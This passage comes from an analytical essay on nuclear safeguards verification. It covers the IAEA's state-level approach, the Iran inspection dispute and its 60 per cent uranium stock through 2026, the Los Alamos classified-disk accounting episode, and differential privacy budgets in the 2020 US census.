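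Mayhew finds the reply on cooperation persuasive because anyone can check the date on a report or a visa. He also points to the IAEA's handling of intelligence before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the agency examined information that the United States was using against Iraq and found it "not authentic". Rockwood adds that the inspectors searched for signs of a revived Iraqi weapons programme, found none, and turned out to be right. This is good evidence that the secretariat can resist its largest funder, although the inspectors had unusually wide access in that case.

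Rockwood's main concern was the law. She thought the dispute had given some states a chance to attack the authority to verify completeness, and that losing this authority would return safeguards to the system that missed Iraq's secret nuclear program. She also found Russia's role surprising, since it has no comprehensive agreement and had supported the earlier reforms. Her legal case is strong, but it answers only part of the objection, because the IAEA can have a clear right to look for secret plants and still choose unfairly where to look.

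Even if the factors are objective, officials must also judge how much weight to give them. Two officials can agree that a state sent its reports six weeks late and disagree about how many extra inspections that justifies. The state can't easily check their reasoning, because the full plan is internal and the secretariat discusses only the relevant parts with the state's government. Under the old criteria, a government could compare its inspections with its neighbour's and complain if similar plants were treated differently. The critics had a reasonable objection to losing this comparison, even if some had other motives for raising it.

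The 2014 document eased the dispute but did not end it. The secretariat extended its plans to more countries, and by the end of 2019 it had written them for 131 states, which held 97 per cent of the safeguarded material in states with comprehensive agreements.

### What specialists say now

*The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020) came out of two years of talks between American and Russian specialists, organised by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington and a research centre in Moscow. The organisers found that disagreements often set former IAEA staff against former government officials, rather than Americans against Russians. The group accepted the state-level concept as valuable but worried that subjective criteria could enter the plans, and it asked for measurable targets. It also said that the IAEA should use outside information to decide what to investigate but base its conclusions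 on its own work. One of the papers, co-written by Berdennikov, called the evaluation of states as a whole perhaps the most important reform of the 1990s.

Bytchkov and Carlson, in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* (2024), think that the changes since 1991 have made safeguards much more effective. They say the older procedures are mostly quantitative, while the newer ones analyse all the available information and give qualitative results. In their account, both rest on the assumption that a state which breaks its agreement will leave physical or informational traces. If inspectors who should be able to find such traces find none, they may conclude that the state has complied.

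The complaint about intelligence persists. In *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, Gevorgyan (2026) interviewed Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, for a Russian research centre whose advisory board includes Rauf. Rauf said the state-level approach had gradually become politicised because the agency relied to some extent on intelligence from certain states. Those states often insist that the IAEA not show the information to the country it concerns. He thought intelligence could justify asking a question, but that the IAEA needed further evidence to do more. He also blamed the wider rivalry between Washington and Moscow, and noted that the United States pays about a quarter of the regular budget. But he thought the agency had regained its reputation for technical independence under Grossi.

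Rauf and the secretariat therefore agree that intelligence may start an inquiry but should not decide it. Secrecy is a harder problem. A government that is told only that "information" points to a secret laboratory can open the building to inspectors, but it can't show that a document is forged without seeing it. The sources also have a reason to want secrecy, because a government that saw the evidence might work out who supplied it.

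### Do inspectors judge intentions?

The claim that safeguards do not judge intentions still holds for declared material. If a drum is missing, inspectors ask where it is. For undeclared material, the IAEA now makes several judgments that weighing material cannot settle, and some come closer to judging motive than others.

Path analysis depends least on whether a government is trusted. Analysts ask what a country could do with its plants, scientists and imports, and they would list the same routes to weapons-usable material for a trusted government as for a distrusted one. The evidence is mostly public or comes from the state itself. Analysts can still be wrong about what is plausible, as most people were about Iraq's use of electromagnetic separation, which other countries had abandoned decades earlier as too inefficient.

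To decide which information to believe, the IAEA has to judge the informant's motive rather than the accused government's. If a rival government reports a secret laboratory, the IAEA has to consider why it is doing so and whether anything else supports the story. Mayhew points out that the allegation has to name a place inspectors can visit to test it. They could not do this with an accusation that a government merely wants a bomb.

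Inspectors come closer to judging the state when they weigh its explanations. If a laboratory finds particles of highly enriched uranium and the state blames imported equipment, the IAEA has to decide whether that is credible. A state with a record of late reports and refused visas may find the agency harder to persuade. The six factors are supposed to affect how much the IAEA inspects and not what it finds, but the same officials plan the inspections and evaluate the results. They judge whether the state has told the truth about its material, not what it wants the material for, since governments also leave material undeclared out of embarrassment, commercial secrecy or carelessness. In practice, though, most people who learn that a government has hidden plutonium will infer a motive.

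Judgment is most explicit in the broader conclusion, which the secretariat draws when it has found no indication that, "in its judgement", would raise a concern. The 2014 document calls this a "safeguards concern" in one place and a "proliferation concern" in another. The first could be any unexplained discrepancy, while the second suggests a worry about weapons, so the line between judging a declaration and judging a motive is not entirely clear even in the text written to defend it.

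Beliefs about a government still affect what an observer concludes when a search finds nothing. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a state has a secret plant, and that the IAEA's search would find signs of it 80 per cent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. If the search would succeed only 20 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 4 per cent. A hostile neighbour who began with a 50 per cent suspicion would still put the chance at about 17 per cent after the better search.

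The IAEA reports that it searched for undeclared material and what it found, but it does not publish a figure for how likely its search is to succeed or say how suspicious anyone should have been beforehand. Each government combines the report with its own opinion of the state, so the secretariat can avoid judging the state's motives but leaves governments to do so. Prior suspicion matters much less with a material balance. If inspectors have counted and measured every can in a store, the plutonium is there whatever a neighbouring state thinks of the government that owns it.

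## Iran and the finding that diversion cannot be ruled out

The IAEA has run into both limits of counting in Iran. Since 2019 it has been asking about uranium that Iran never declared, and since June 2025 it has been unable to count most of the uranium that Iran did declare. Public debate about Iran tends to merge three claims: that Iran has diverted nuclear material, that the IAEA cannot verify that it has not, and that Iran means to build a bomb. Inspectors could establish diversion by comparing Iran's records with its stock. The second claim describes what inspectors have been able to check, and only the third is about the government's intentions.

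### The weapons file, 2011 to 2015

In November 2011 the IAEA described what it called "possible military dimensions" of Iran's nuclear programme in an annex to its regular report on the country. It drew on its own inquiries, Iran's answers and material from more than ten governments, and judged the information credible overall. Iran appeared to have worked on fast detonators, computer models of an imploding core and fitting a new payload into a missile's nose cone. Most of this work seemed to belong to an organised programme that stopped in late 2003. Iran dismissed the evidence as forged.

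Most of this work would have left the nuclear accounts unchanged, so the inspectors had to ask what the objects were for. In its final assessment of December 2015, the IAEA accepted that detonators of this type had growing civilian and conventional military uses, but found that Iran's had features relevant to a nuclear device. It concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort on weapon-related work before the end of 2003 and had done some of it later, but had not advanced beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain technical skills. It found no credible signs of such work after 2009 or of any diversion of nuclear material connected with it. The Board closed the file that month, after the 2015 nuclear deal.

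The IAEA had come close to judging purpose, although it described activities "relevant to" a nuclear explosive, not a decision to build one. A detonator can be relevant to a bomb whatever its owner intends, but few other projects would need all of these activities at once. The IAEA had also found weapons work without finding diversion, so a state can work on weapons without diverting nuclear material.

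### The uranium metal experiments

Between 1995 and 2000, staff at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories in Tehran made uranium metal without declaring it. Uranium metal is used in weapon cores, though it also has civilian uses. The IAEA later tried to draw up a material balance for the experiments. Some of the uranium is still unaccounted for, and the IAEA cannot tell whether the laboratory used it up, mixed it with declared material or left it outside safeguards. The Board cited the result of this balance in its resolution of 12 June 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

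The Board did not state the amount. If the uranium was natural, as one would expect in such experiments, one significant quantity (SQ) would be ten tonnes. The gap therefore probably matters as a clue, not as weapon material.

Inspectors had also found particles of processed uranium at places that Iran had never declared. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report*, notes that in May 2025 the IAEA for the first time linked four such places to the missing uranium. The IAEA concluded that three of them had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. At the fourth, Turquzabad, Iran had kept unknown nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from 2009 to 2018. Iran then moved these items, and the IAEA does not know where they are.

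The material balance showed only that some material was unexplained. To conclude that Iran had a structured programme, the IAEA had to combine the balance with the particles, signs that Iran had cleaned up some of the places, and explanations from Iran that it did not find technically credible. In its comments on the assessment, Iran attributed the contamination to sabotage or another malicious act. Sabotage could put particles in the soil, but it does not explain well a gap in the balance of experiments that Iranian scientists carried out themselves. Most of the IAEA's inference concerns whether Iran hid material, and the evidence for that is strong. The word "structured" also implies that somebody organised the work for a reason, which no measurement can show.

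### The resolution of June 2025

The Board adopted its resolution by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions, as UN Geneva (2025) reported. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, according to DW, and two members did not vote. The resolution contained three separate findings:

- Iran's many failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance with its safeguards agreement.
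- The IAEA was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of material to nuclear explosives. These are the words of paragraph 19 of the model agreement, which is Article 19 of Iran's.
- Grossi's inability to give assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful raised questions for the Security Council.

None of these is a finding that Iran diverted anything. The non-compliance was a failure to answer questions and provide access. The Board also left the timing and content of its formal report to the Security Council to be decided later.

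The phrase "exclusively peaceful" goes further than the rest because it describes the character of a programme, while a material balance shows only where material is. Grossi did not say the programme was military. But readers who learn that he cannot call it peaceful will probably take that as an accusation, and the Board treated the fact that he could not as a reason for concern about international security.

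The paragraph 19 finding was based on older material that Iran had never declared. On the day of the vote, inspectors still had access to Iran's declared enrichment plants and had verified nearly all of its most highly enriched uranium, but they lost that access within a day.

### The last count: 440.9 kilograms

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its checks when the attacks began and had decided by the end of the month to withdraw its inspectors. Grossi's report of 4 June 2026, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), gives its last estimate of the stock, for 13 June 2025. Most of it was uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process:

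| Enrichment | Uranium in the hexafluoride | Significant quantities, if all at the upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 2 per cent | 2,391.1 kg | 0.6 |
| Up to 5 per cent | 6,024.4 kg | 4.0 |
| Up to 20 per cent | 184.1 kg | 1.5 |
| Up to 60 per cent | 440.9 kg | 10.6 |

In the last row, 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contains 264.5 kg of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.6). One SQ of highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, so this batch equals about 10.6 SQs (264.5 / 25). It made up about 5 per cent of the weight in the table and more than 60 per cent of the SQs. The Associated Press (2025) likewise reported that the batch could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs.

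Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg. The IAEA estimated the other 8 kg, about a fifth of an SQ, from Iran's statements and the plants' past operating records. The total was therefore a good estimate at the time.

Nobody has measured this uranium since the strikes, so there is no measured closing stock from which to calculate a MUF. Newspapers often describe it as "unaccounted for", which can wrongly suggest that inspectors looked and found it missing. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judged it likely that the 60 per cent uranium had survived.

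The inspectors also have no record from seals or cameras at the bombed plants, so they have lost continuity of knowledge. The IAEA aims to check this kind of material monthly. It said in a November 2025 report that the longer it goes without verifying the stock, the greater the risk that it cannot give any assurance. By the end of November 2026, the stock had gone unverified for more than 17 months.

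If Iran presents the missing uranium, inspectors can weigh it again, but other gaps are permanent. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and monitoring equipment that the 2015 deal had required, and in September 2025 the IAEA reported that it could not restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges and rotors Iran had made. The IAEA therefore cannot say how much equipment might be available for a secret enrichment plant, and that amount affects how fast anyone could use the missing uranium.

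Satellite images help only a little, because they don't show what a vehicle is carrying. In early 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. Uranium makes up about two-thirds of the weight of the hexafluoride, so the whole 60 per cent stock weighs roughly 650 kg without its containers, and a few vehicles could carry it.

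### From Cairo to the Security Council

On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, which replied that a safeguards agreement cannot be suspended. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites, including the bombed ones. Later that month Britain, France and Germany completed a "snapback" that restored six older Security Council resolutions, as Britain's delegate recounted in the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation*. The resolutions require Iran to suspend all enrichment.

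The IAEA told its Board in November that inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities that autumn, but not to the damaged ones. On 20 November the Board asked for regular reports on the stockpile's location, quantity, chemical form and enrichment. The same day, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

The IAEA warned Iran in January 2026 that without reports and access it could not conclude that nobody had diverted declared material. Iran replied that aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The IAEA also asked to examine the design of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared just before the strikes. It did not know exactly where the plant was, so it offered to examine the design in Tehran. Iran answered that the plant had been attacked.

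On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and verification stopped a second time. When the Board met in June, the only recent inspection had been at the Bushehr power reactor. The Board again found that the IAEA could not rule out diversion, in a resolution also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The June 2025 finding concerned undeclared material, and the 2026 finding also concerned declared uranium that the IAEA had been unable to check for a year.

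A diplomatic settlement seemed possible for a few weeks. The presidents of the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 17 June, according to a Persian text of Grossi's November report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026). Under a final deal, Iran's enriched uranium would be handled by means that included diluting it on site under IAEA supervision. Dilution to just below 20 per cent would have reduced the 60 per cent stock from 10.6 SQs to about 3.5, and inspectors could have confirmed it with instruments, without having to trust Iran. President Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

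The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in September:

| Date | For | Against | Abstained | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Found non-compliance and an inability to rule out diversion |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Repeated the finding on diversion and demanded information and access |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |

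In the earlier Iranian case, the Board took about five months to move from a finding in September 2005 to a referral in February 2006, according to Asia Business Daily's *IAEA Adopts Resolution on Iran's Failure to Fulfill Nuclear Inspection Obligations*. This time it took fifteen months. The period without inspections had grown longer, but the rising vote does not show that evidence of diversion had grown.

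### Who claimed what

The IAEA has not claimed that Iran diverted nuclear material. Tabnak, an Iranian outlet with an interest in saying so, correctly made this point in its introduction to the November report.

The IAEA has repeatedly said that it cannot verify the absence of diversion. Grossi told the Security Council so on 27 October 2026. According to Arab News, he added that remote monitoring had shown no sign of attempts to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities, but that nothing could replace access. On 18 November he told the Board that he could not confirm that Iran's activities were peaceful, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. He cited missing information and access, not any new sign of weapons work.

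On 17 June 2025, soon after the first strikes, Grossi told CNN that the IAEA did not have "any proof of a systematic effort" by Iran to move to a nuclear weapon. He was reporting that inspectors had not found evidence of such plans, which does not establish that Iran had none.

The governments that used force did claim that Iran was moving toward a bomb. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said as the attacks began that Iran had taken steps to turn its enriched uranium into weapons. Trump said a few days later that Iran had been very close to having one. He dismissed the view of his director of national intelligence, who had told Congress in March that American agencies judged that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel may have had evidence that it did not publish. But Trump and his intelligence agencies disagreed about Iran's intentions even with access to the same secret information,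 and inspectors could not have settled that disagreement by measuring nuclear material.

Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is some evidence of a weapons plan, but weaker evidence than it would be from a country that nobody had bombed. A government that had moved uranium to a secret workshop would certainly refuse, but so might one that wanted to keep its stock as a bargaining chip or feared that an inspection report would help its enemies choose targets. Iran has given this last reason, saying that the IAEA would pass secrets to the attackers, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026).

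### Iran's case and its supporters

Iran denies that it wants nuclear weapons. Its ambassador told the Board on the day of the June 2025 vote that the IAEA's report had confirmed there was no evidence of non-compliance or diversion (Najafi, 2025, *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi*). He was right that the IAEA had not found diversion. But a state can also break its agreement by withholding answers, which is non-compliance, and the IAEA had concluded that Iran failed to declare material at three places.

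Iran also argued that the NPT does not forbid enrichment to 60 per cent and that the stock was under full IAEA monitoring at the time. The first point is correct, and the second was largely correct for the 60 per cent material. The restored Security Council resolutions do forbid enrichment, but Russia and China dispute that the snapback was valid. In October 2026 Iran sent the IAEA a note objecting to the September resolution. Grossi replied that the Board's recent resolutions concerned possible undeclared material that the IAEA had identified since 2020, and had not reopened the issues in the 2015 assessment.

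Iran's strongest argument is that Israeli and American attacks caused the gap in the records. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iranian state television, reported Najafi's complaint that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect. The IAEA's inspectors were at work until Israel attacked. The United States bombed the plants and then, as a member of the Board, joined Britain, France and Germany in accusing Iran of "stonewalling" over access to them. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported the four countries' joint statement that no technical obstacle kept the inspectors out.

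This argument has no bearing under Paragraph 19, which applies regardless of why the IAEA is unable to verify. That spares the Board from having to judge Iran's motives, but it also lets a government help to destroy a record and then vote on the consequences. Iran's case weakens with time, however. The attacks explain why inspectors left in June 2025, but they explain less well why Iran has given no written account of what happened to the uranium. Iran could provide one without letting anyone near a damaged site, unless it fears that the account itself would help an attacker.

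Russia and China joined Iran in arguing that it was keeping inspectors out for their own safety. Grossi answered that his inspectors had worked throughout the war in Ukraine, which he considered worse. His reply answers the safety argument well but doesn't address the concern about targeting. Russia and China can veto new sanctions, so the Board's report does not guarantee Security Council action.

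Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 that it would resume full safeguards once legal and practical conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). On 15 November a deputy foreign minister said inspectors would not see the damaged plants until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. JNS (2026) reported that on 29 November the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation demanded that the IAEA first condemn the strikes.

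If inspectors return, they will begin by weighing what is left. If they find nearly all of the 440.9 kg, most of the worry about diversion of that stock will disappear without anyone having to judge Iran's intentions. A shortfall would be harder to interpret, because bombs may have ruptured or buried cylinders, and hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air and leaves residues that are hard to collect and measure. If the inspectors could account for the 60 per cent uranium only to within 10 per cent, the uncertainty would be 44 kg, slightly more than one SQ.

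## What makes something countable, and whether information has ever been

Weighing could settle much of the argument about Iran's declared uranium because uranium has properties that most things governments worry about lack. Six seem to matter most. This list is inferred from the nuclear case. No IAEA document contains it, and a specialist might divide it differently.

### Six conditions for counting

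*Necessity* means that the harm cannot be done without the thing inspectors count. Nuclear material meets this condition for every known nuclear weapon. If physicists found a way to set off a fusion weapon without a fission explosive, its builders would need no plutonium or enriched uranium, and the country's nuclear material accounts could all balance while they worked. The condition depends on what a material can do rather than what it is called. For example, under paragraph 36 of the IAEA's model agreement, the agency must exempt, at a state's request, plutonium that is more than 80 per cent plutonium-238, an isotope that gives off too much heat to be practical in a weapon.

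*Conservation* means that the amount changes only in ways the books can record. Paragraph 107 lists all of them, including "other loss" for accidents and theft. Because the list is complete, a gap in the balance means somebody has mismeasured, misrecorded or removed something. If a thief could copy plutonium like a computer file, he could leave the original in its can. Inspectors would weigh every can, find nothing missing, and not know that a second stock existed.

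*Measurability* means that an outsider can find the amount independently and knows roughly how wrong the figure may be. Paragraph 74 also lets inspectors check the calibration of the operator's instruments. Inspectors need independent measurements to catch a careful forger, and they need to know the measurement error to judge whether a shortfall of 1 kg points to theft or a bad scale.

A *threshold* exists if the harm becomes implausible below some amount. Specialists dispute where the threshold for plutonium lies, but the agreement relies on there being one. Without it, inspectors would have to pursue a missing gram as hard as a missing tonne. A state can ask the IAEA to exempt up to 1 kg in total of plutonium and enriched uranium. Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent counts towards this limit at its weight multiplied by five times the square of its enrichment, so 80 kg of reactor fuel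 at 5 per cent uses up the whole kilogram. Unlike the significant quantity, this formula does not jump at 20 per cent. The drafters also expected states to split shipments, so paragraph 92 requires a state to report small exports to the same country if together they pass the reporting limit within three months.

*Delay* means that turning the thing into harm takes time, as the IAEA's timeliness goals assume, though plutonium metal barely meets this condition. If the material could be used as a weapon the moment it left the building, inspectors could only report what had already happened.

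*Closure* means that an item can be used up or recovered, so that its entry in the books can end. Under paragraph 11, safeguards end once the IAEA determines that the material has been consumed, has become too dilute for any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards, or is practicably irrecoverable. If a state merely finds it impractical for now to recover material from its residues, paragraph 35 requires it to consult the IAEA about what checks should continue. Without closure, the accounts could only grow, and a state could never clear its books by destroying or diluting what it held. Plutonium already comes close to this, because half of its main isotope remains after 24,000 years, so most of it stays on the books unless a reactor burns it.

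Safeguards could still work, though less well, without a threshold, delay or closure, but they depend on necessity and conservation. If either of those were missing, inspectors could do their job perfectly and still learn nothing about weapons.

Information seems to meet both conditions poorly, since people can copy it and often discover it independently. But governments and statisticians have tried to account for it, in two different ways.

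### Numbered copies and registered disks

The older method is to count the objects that carry secrets. An office can stamp a number on every copy of a secret paper, make each reader sign for it, check the shelves against its list of copies, and record who destroyed each one. This system has most of the parts of material accountancy, including receipts, shipments, a physical inventory and a way to close an entry.

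Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons for the United States, kept registers of this kind for disks and removable hard drives, officially called classified removable electronic media (CREM). *Sixty Percent Conceptual Design Report* (Gardiner, Graton and colleagues, 2003) proposed replacing Los Alamos's many separate tracking systems with one. Staff from the laboratory's nuclear safeguards groups worked on the project, and the plan resembles the seals and cameras at a plutonium store. Each disk would carry an electronic tag, antennas at the vault doors would detect the tag, and a chip in the employee's badge would show who was carrying the disk. The system's main objective was to "identify the location and person responsible for any CREM in the database".

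The plan does not cover a disk that nobody has entered in the database, and it relies on the contents staying on the disk. Gardiner and colleagues knew that tags would not be enough, so they also suggested random searches of people leaving classified buildings. They proposed giving staff a screen and keyboard with no local disks, which would leave fewer objects to lose.

### The Los Alamos disks

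A year later, an inventory at Los Alamos found that two disks were missing. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs Complex-Wide Stand-Down of Classified Operations* (2004) describes them as zip disks containing classified material that staff could not locate on 7 July. On 14 July a laser partially blinded a student at the laboratory, and two days later the director stopped almost all work there. On 23 July the department ordered every site that used such media to stop handling them until it had completed an inventory.

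The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later tried to find out what the shutdown had cost. *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) cites the laboratory's estimate of $121 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that oversees the weapons laboratories, put the upper limit at $370 million. GAO trusted neither figure because nobody had recorded the hours staff spent on the shutdown. The money also paid for safety reviews unrelated to disks. Still, some of the riskiest work did not fully resume until May 2005.

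In January 2005 NNSA (2005) announced that several investigations had confirmed the disks never existed. CBS News reported that a separate FBI investigation supported the finding. GAO explains in a footnote that staff had created inventory numbers for two disks that nobody then made, and that the employees responsible later falsified the records to cover up the error. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that the department found no loss of classified material but severe weaknesses in the laboratory's culture. The department cut the University of California's fee for running the laboratory to $2.9 million out of a possible $8.7 million.

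In nuclear terms, the book inventory was two items and the physical inventory was zero. The register did produce an alarm, and somebody followed it up, unlike at THORP, where staff did not follow up a shortfall in their accounts. But an entry for a can of plutonium normally rests on a measurement of the can. These entries rested on somebody having issued a number, so the laboratory could record a disk before it existed. It then had to prove that nobody had made the disks, which it could not do by searching a building.

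The opposite mistake also occurred. In March 2004 the laboratory concluded that somebody had destroyed a classified disk without the proper paperwork, which left its entry open after the disk was gone. GAO told Congress that Los Alamos later could not account for nine items while moving its media to another building, and that the department concluded staff had probably destroyed them before the move. An inspector who closes an entry because staff probably destroyed the item is relying on a judgment about the staff.

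A register of this kind can balance. At Sandia National Laboratories, another weapons laboratory, employees found and checked some 14,000 items during the 2004 shutdown. Sandia reported that all were accounted for, and an NNSA team checked the result. At NNSA's own offices in Albuquerque, the same exercise found a discrepancy in the accounting for three electronic copies of one classified document, according to NNSA (2004). Los Alamos itself destroyed about 15,000 items and moved the other 20,000 into 20 vaults. By early 2005 its rules allowed for weekly inventories. With fewer objects in fewer places, staff are less likely to make either mistake.

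### What a reader takes away

Even a perfect register shows only where the disks are. In 2006 police searched the home of a Los Alamos subcontractor and recovered classified information on a thumb drive and in documents. GAO wrote that the subcontractor had a security clearance and had removed the information from a highly classified part of the laboratory. A register may not reveal this kind of removal, because an unregistered thumb drive cannot show up as missing and someone who copies a file can leave the original in its vault.

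A reader can also remember a document, so when an engineer who has studied a secret drawing resigns, the office can collect the drawing but not what she learned from it. Los Alamos was not always sure of collecting even the papers. The chairman's statement in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *A Review of Ongoing Management Concerns at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) cites an audit of 305 employees, 40 per cent of whom had not followed the procedures for leaving. He concluded that there was no assurance that anybody had accounted for the classified documents they held.

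People remember the secrets they read, so governments vet them beforehand and punish those who reveal a secret. Both measures rely on judgments about character and motive, which counting was supposed to replace. The register cannot show that a secret is safe, but it makes carelessness easier to notice and, after a leak, gives investigators a list of people who had the document.

### A budget for answers

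A census office wants people to read its tables, but it has promised to keep each person's answers confidential. Each table reveals a little about the people in it, and someone who combines enough tables can reconstruct individual records.

Differential privacy is a way to limit this. It concerns the method an office uses to turn its records into published answers, and it requires that changing any one person's record should make little difference to what the office is likely to publish. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, give the formal definition. Let M be a method that includes some randomness, and let x and x′ be two databases that differ in one record. M is differentially private with privacy loss ε if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

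P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ E)

If ε is zero, the two probabilities are equal, and the output reveals nothing about any individual or anything else in the data. If ε is 0.1, changing one person's record can make an output at most about 11 per cent more likely. A looser form of the definition adds a small term, δ, to the right-hand side, which allows the limit to fail with roughly that probability.

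An office meets the definition by adding enough random noise to each answer to hide the most that one record could change it. A count of sick residents needs only a little noise because one person changes it by at most one, while a town's total income needs far more because one billionaire can change it enormously.

If an office gives two answers, each with fresh noise, at losses of ε₁ and ε₂, the total loss is at most ε₁ + ε₂, even if the asker chose the second question after seeing the first answer. This is because the probability of a particular pair of answers is the product of two probabilities. Changing one person's record can multiply these by at most e^ε₁ and e^ε₂, so it can multiply the product by at most e^(ε₁+ε₂).

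The office can then set a total in advance and count each answer against it, which is why statisticians call the total a *privacy budget*.

### Ten questions about a town

A hypothetical health office has records on 2,000 residents, 120 of whom have diabetes. It sets a total privacy budget of 1 and uses 0.1 of it for each count. The usual method then adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14, and the answer falls within 30 of the true count about 95 per cent of the time. A researcher who asks how many residents have diabetes might receive the answer 111.

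An insurer wants to know whether one resident, Alice, has diabetes, and knows that she is the town's only dentist. The insurer asks how many residents have diabetes, and then how many residents who are not dentists have it. An official reading these questions might see nothing wrong with them. If the office gave exact answers of 120 and 119, the insurer would know that Alice has diabetes. With noise added to the answers, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 20, so the insurer could not detect a gap of one.

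The insurer can keep asking and average the answers, which is what the budget prevents. Suppose the insurer already knows everybody else's record and thinks there is an even chance that Alice has diabetes. The table gives the most that the answers could raise that estimate, whatever questions the insurer chose:

| Questions answered | Total loss (ε) | Greatest change in the odds | A 50 per cent suspicion could rise to |
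| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52 per cent |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.6 times | 62 per cent |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.7 times | 73 per cent |
| 20 | 2.0 | 7.4 times | 88 per cent |
| 50 | 5.0 | 148 times | 99 per cent |

The office stops after ten. For a shared advisor, the most important feature is that the office never has to decide whether the insurer had a bad motive, because a researcher uses up the same 0.1 for the same count.

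The rule has drawbacks, though. If the insurer uses up the ten questions, the researcher gets nothing, however valuable the eleventh question might be. The office could also use the whole budget on a single answer with a standard deviation of only 1.4, so somebody has to choose between ten rough figures and one good one. The budget also has to cover everyone together, because if ten insurers each had a budget of 1 and shared their answers, the total loss could reach 10, which would allow the odds to change by a factor of about 22,000.

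### The 2020 census

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to protect the 2020 census figures that states need to redraw their electoral districts. According to Abowd and colleagues, most of whom worked at the bureau, this replaced the swapping of some households' records, which the bureau had used from 1990 to 2010. The bureau could not publish the details of the swapping without weakening the protection. With differential privacy, it can publish the method and all the settings and keep only the random numbers secret.

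The system first makes noisy counts for the whole country, then works down through smaller areas, adjusting each level to fit the one above, as *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) explains. *Census TopDown* (2022) compares the privacy-loss budget to a fiscal one, because officials divide it among tables and geographic levels until none is left.

With so many tables, simple addition overstates the loss, because the noise in a thousand answers is unlikely to produce the worst case every time. The bureau therefore counts in another unit, ρ, which also adds up but allows for this. A thousand answers at an ε of 0.1 each have a total ε of 100 by simple addition. The standard formula converts them to a total ρ of 5, which corresponds to an ε of about 22 if one accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the limit fails.

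The redistricting figures had a total ρ of 2.63. The standard conversion, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), gives an ε of about 18 when δ is one in ten billion. Taken alone, an ε of 18 would allow the odds about a person to change by a factor of tens of millions, which guarantees very little. Abowd and colleagues warn that any single conversion gives a very incomplete picture of the protection. Their warning is fair, since the figure describes the worst case for an attacker who combines every published table, but it also means that a citizen cannot easily tell from the budget how safe she is.

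A committee of Census Bureau officials set the total privacy loss, generally by specifying how accurate the figures had to be and then seeking the smallest loss that would allow that accuracy. Accuracy mattered because census figures guide at least $675 billion of federal spending a year. The total therefore depends as much on what users needed as on how much disclosure would be harmful, and the IAEA's significant quantities are a similar compromise.

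The bureau also left some figures out of the accounting. It published the country's total population exactly, as a matter of policy, and Abowd and colleagues left for later work the question of how such exact figures change the meaning of the guarantee. The census is also a limited precedent because the bureau chose the tables itself and published them for everyone, so it never had to refuse one user's question because another had used up the budget.

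### Why the budget works

The budget depends on fixed data. The bureau holds a finite set of records and knows what is in it, so it can work out in advance how much any one record could change a table. If it collected new facts about the same people and published those too, the new losses would add to the old ones.

It also needs a precisely defined harm, which here is learning something about a person that depends on her own record being in the data. Abowd and colleagues distinguish this from statistical inference. If the tables show that most men over 80 in a county live alone, a reader may guess that a particular man does, and that guess does not count against the budget. A census office can accept this because such facts are the reason for having a census. The definition depends only on whether a fact comes from one person's record, not on whether the fact is dangerous.

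The noise puts a limit on the privacy loss. An exact count has no finite ε, because an attacker who knows everybody else's record can subtract those records from the count and learn the remaining one with certainty. The office therefore has to make every answer slightly wrong, and its users have to accept that.

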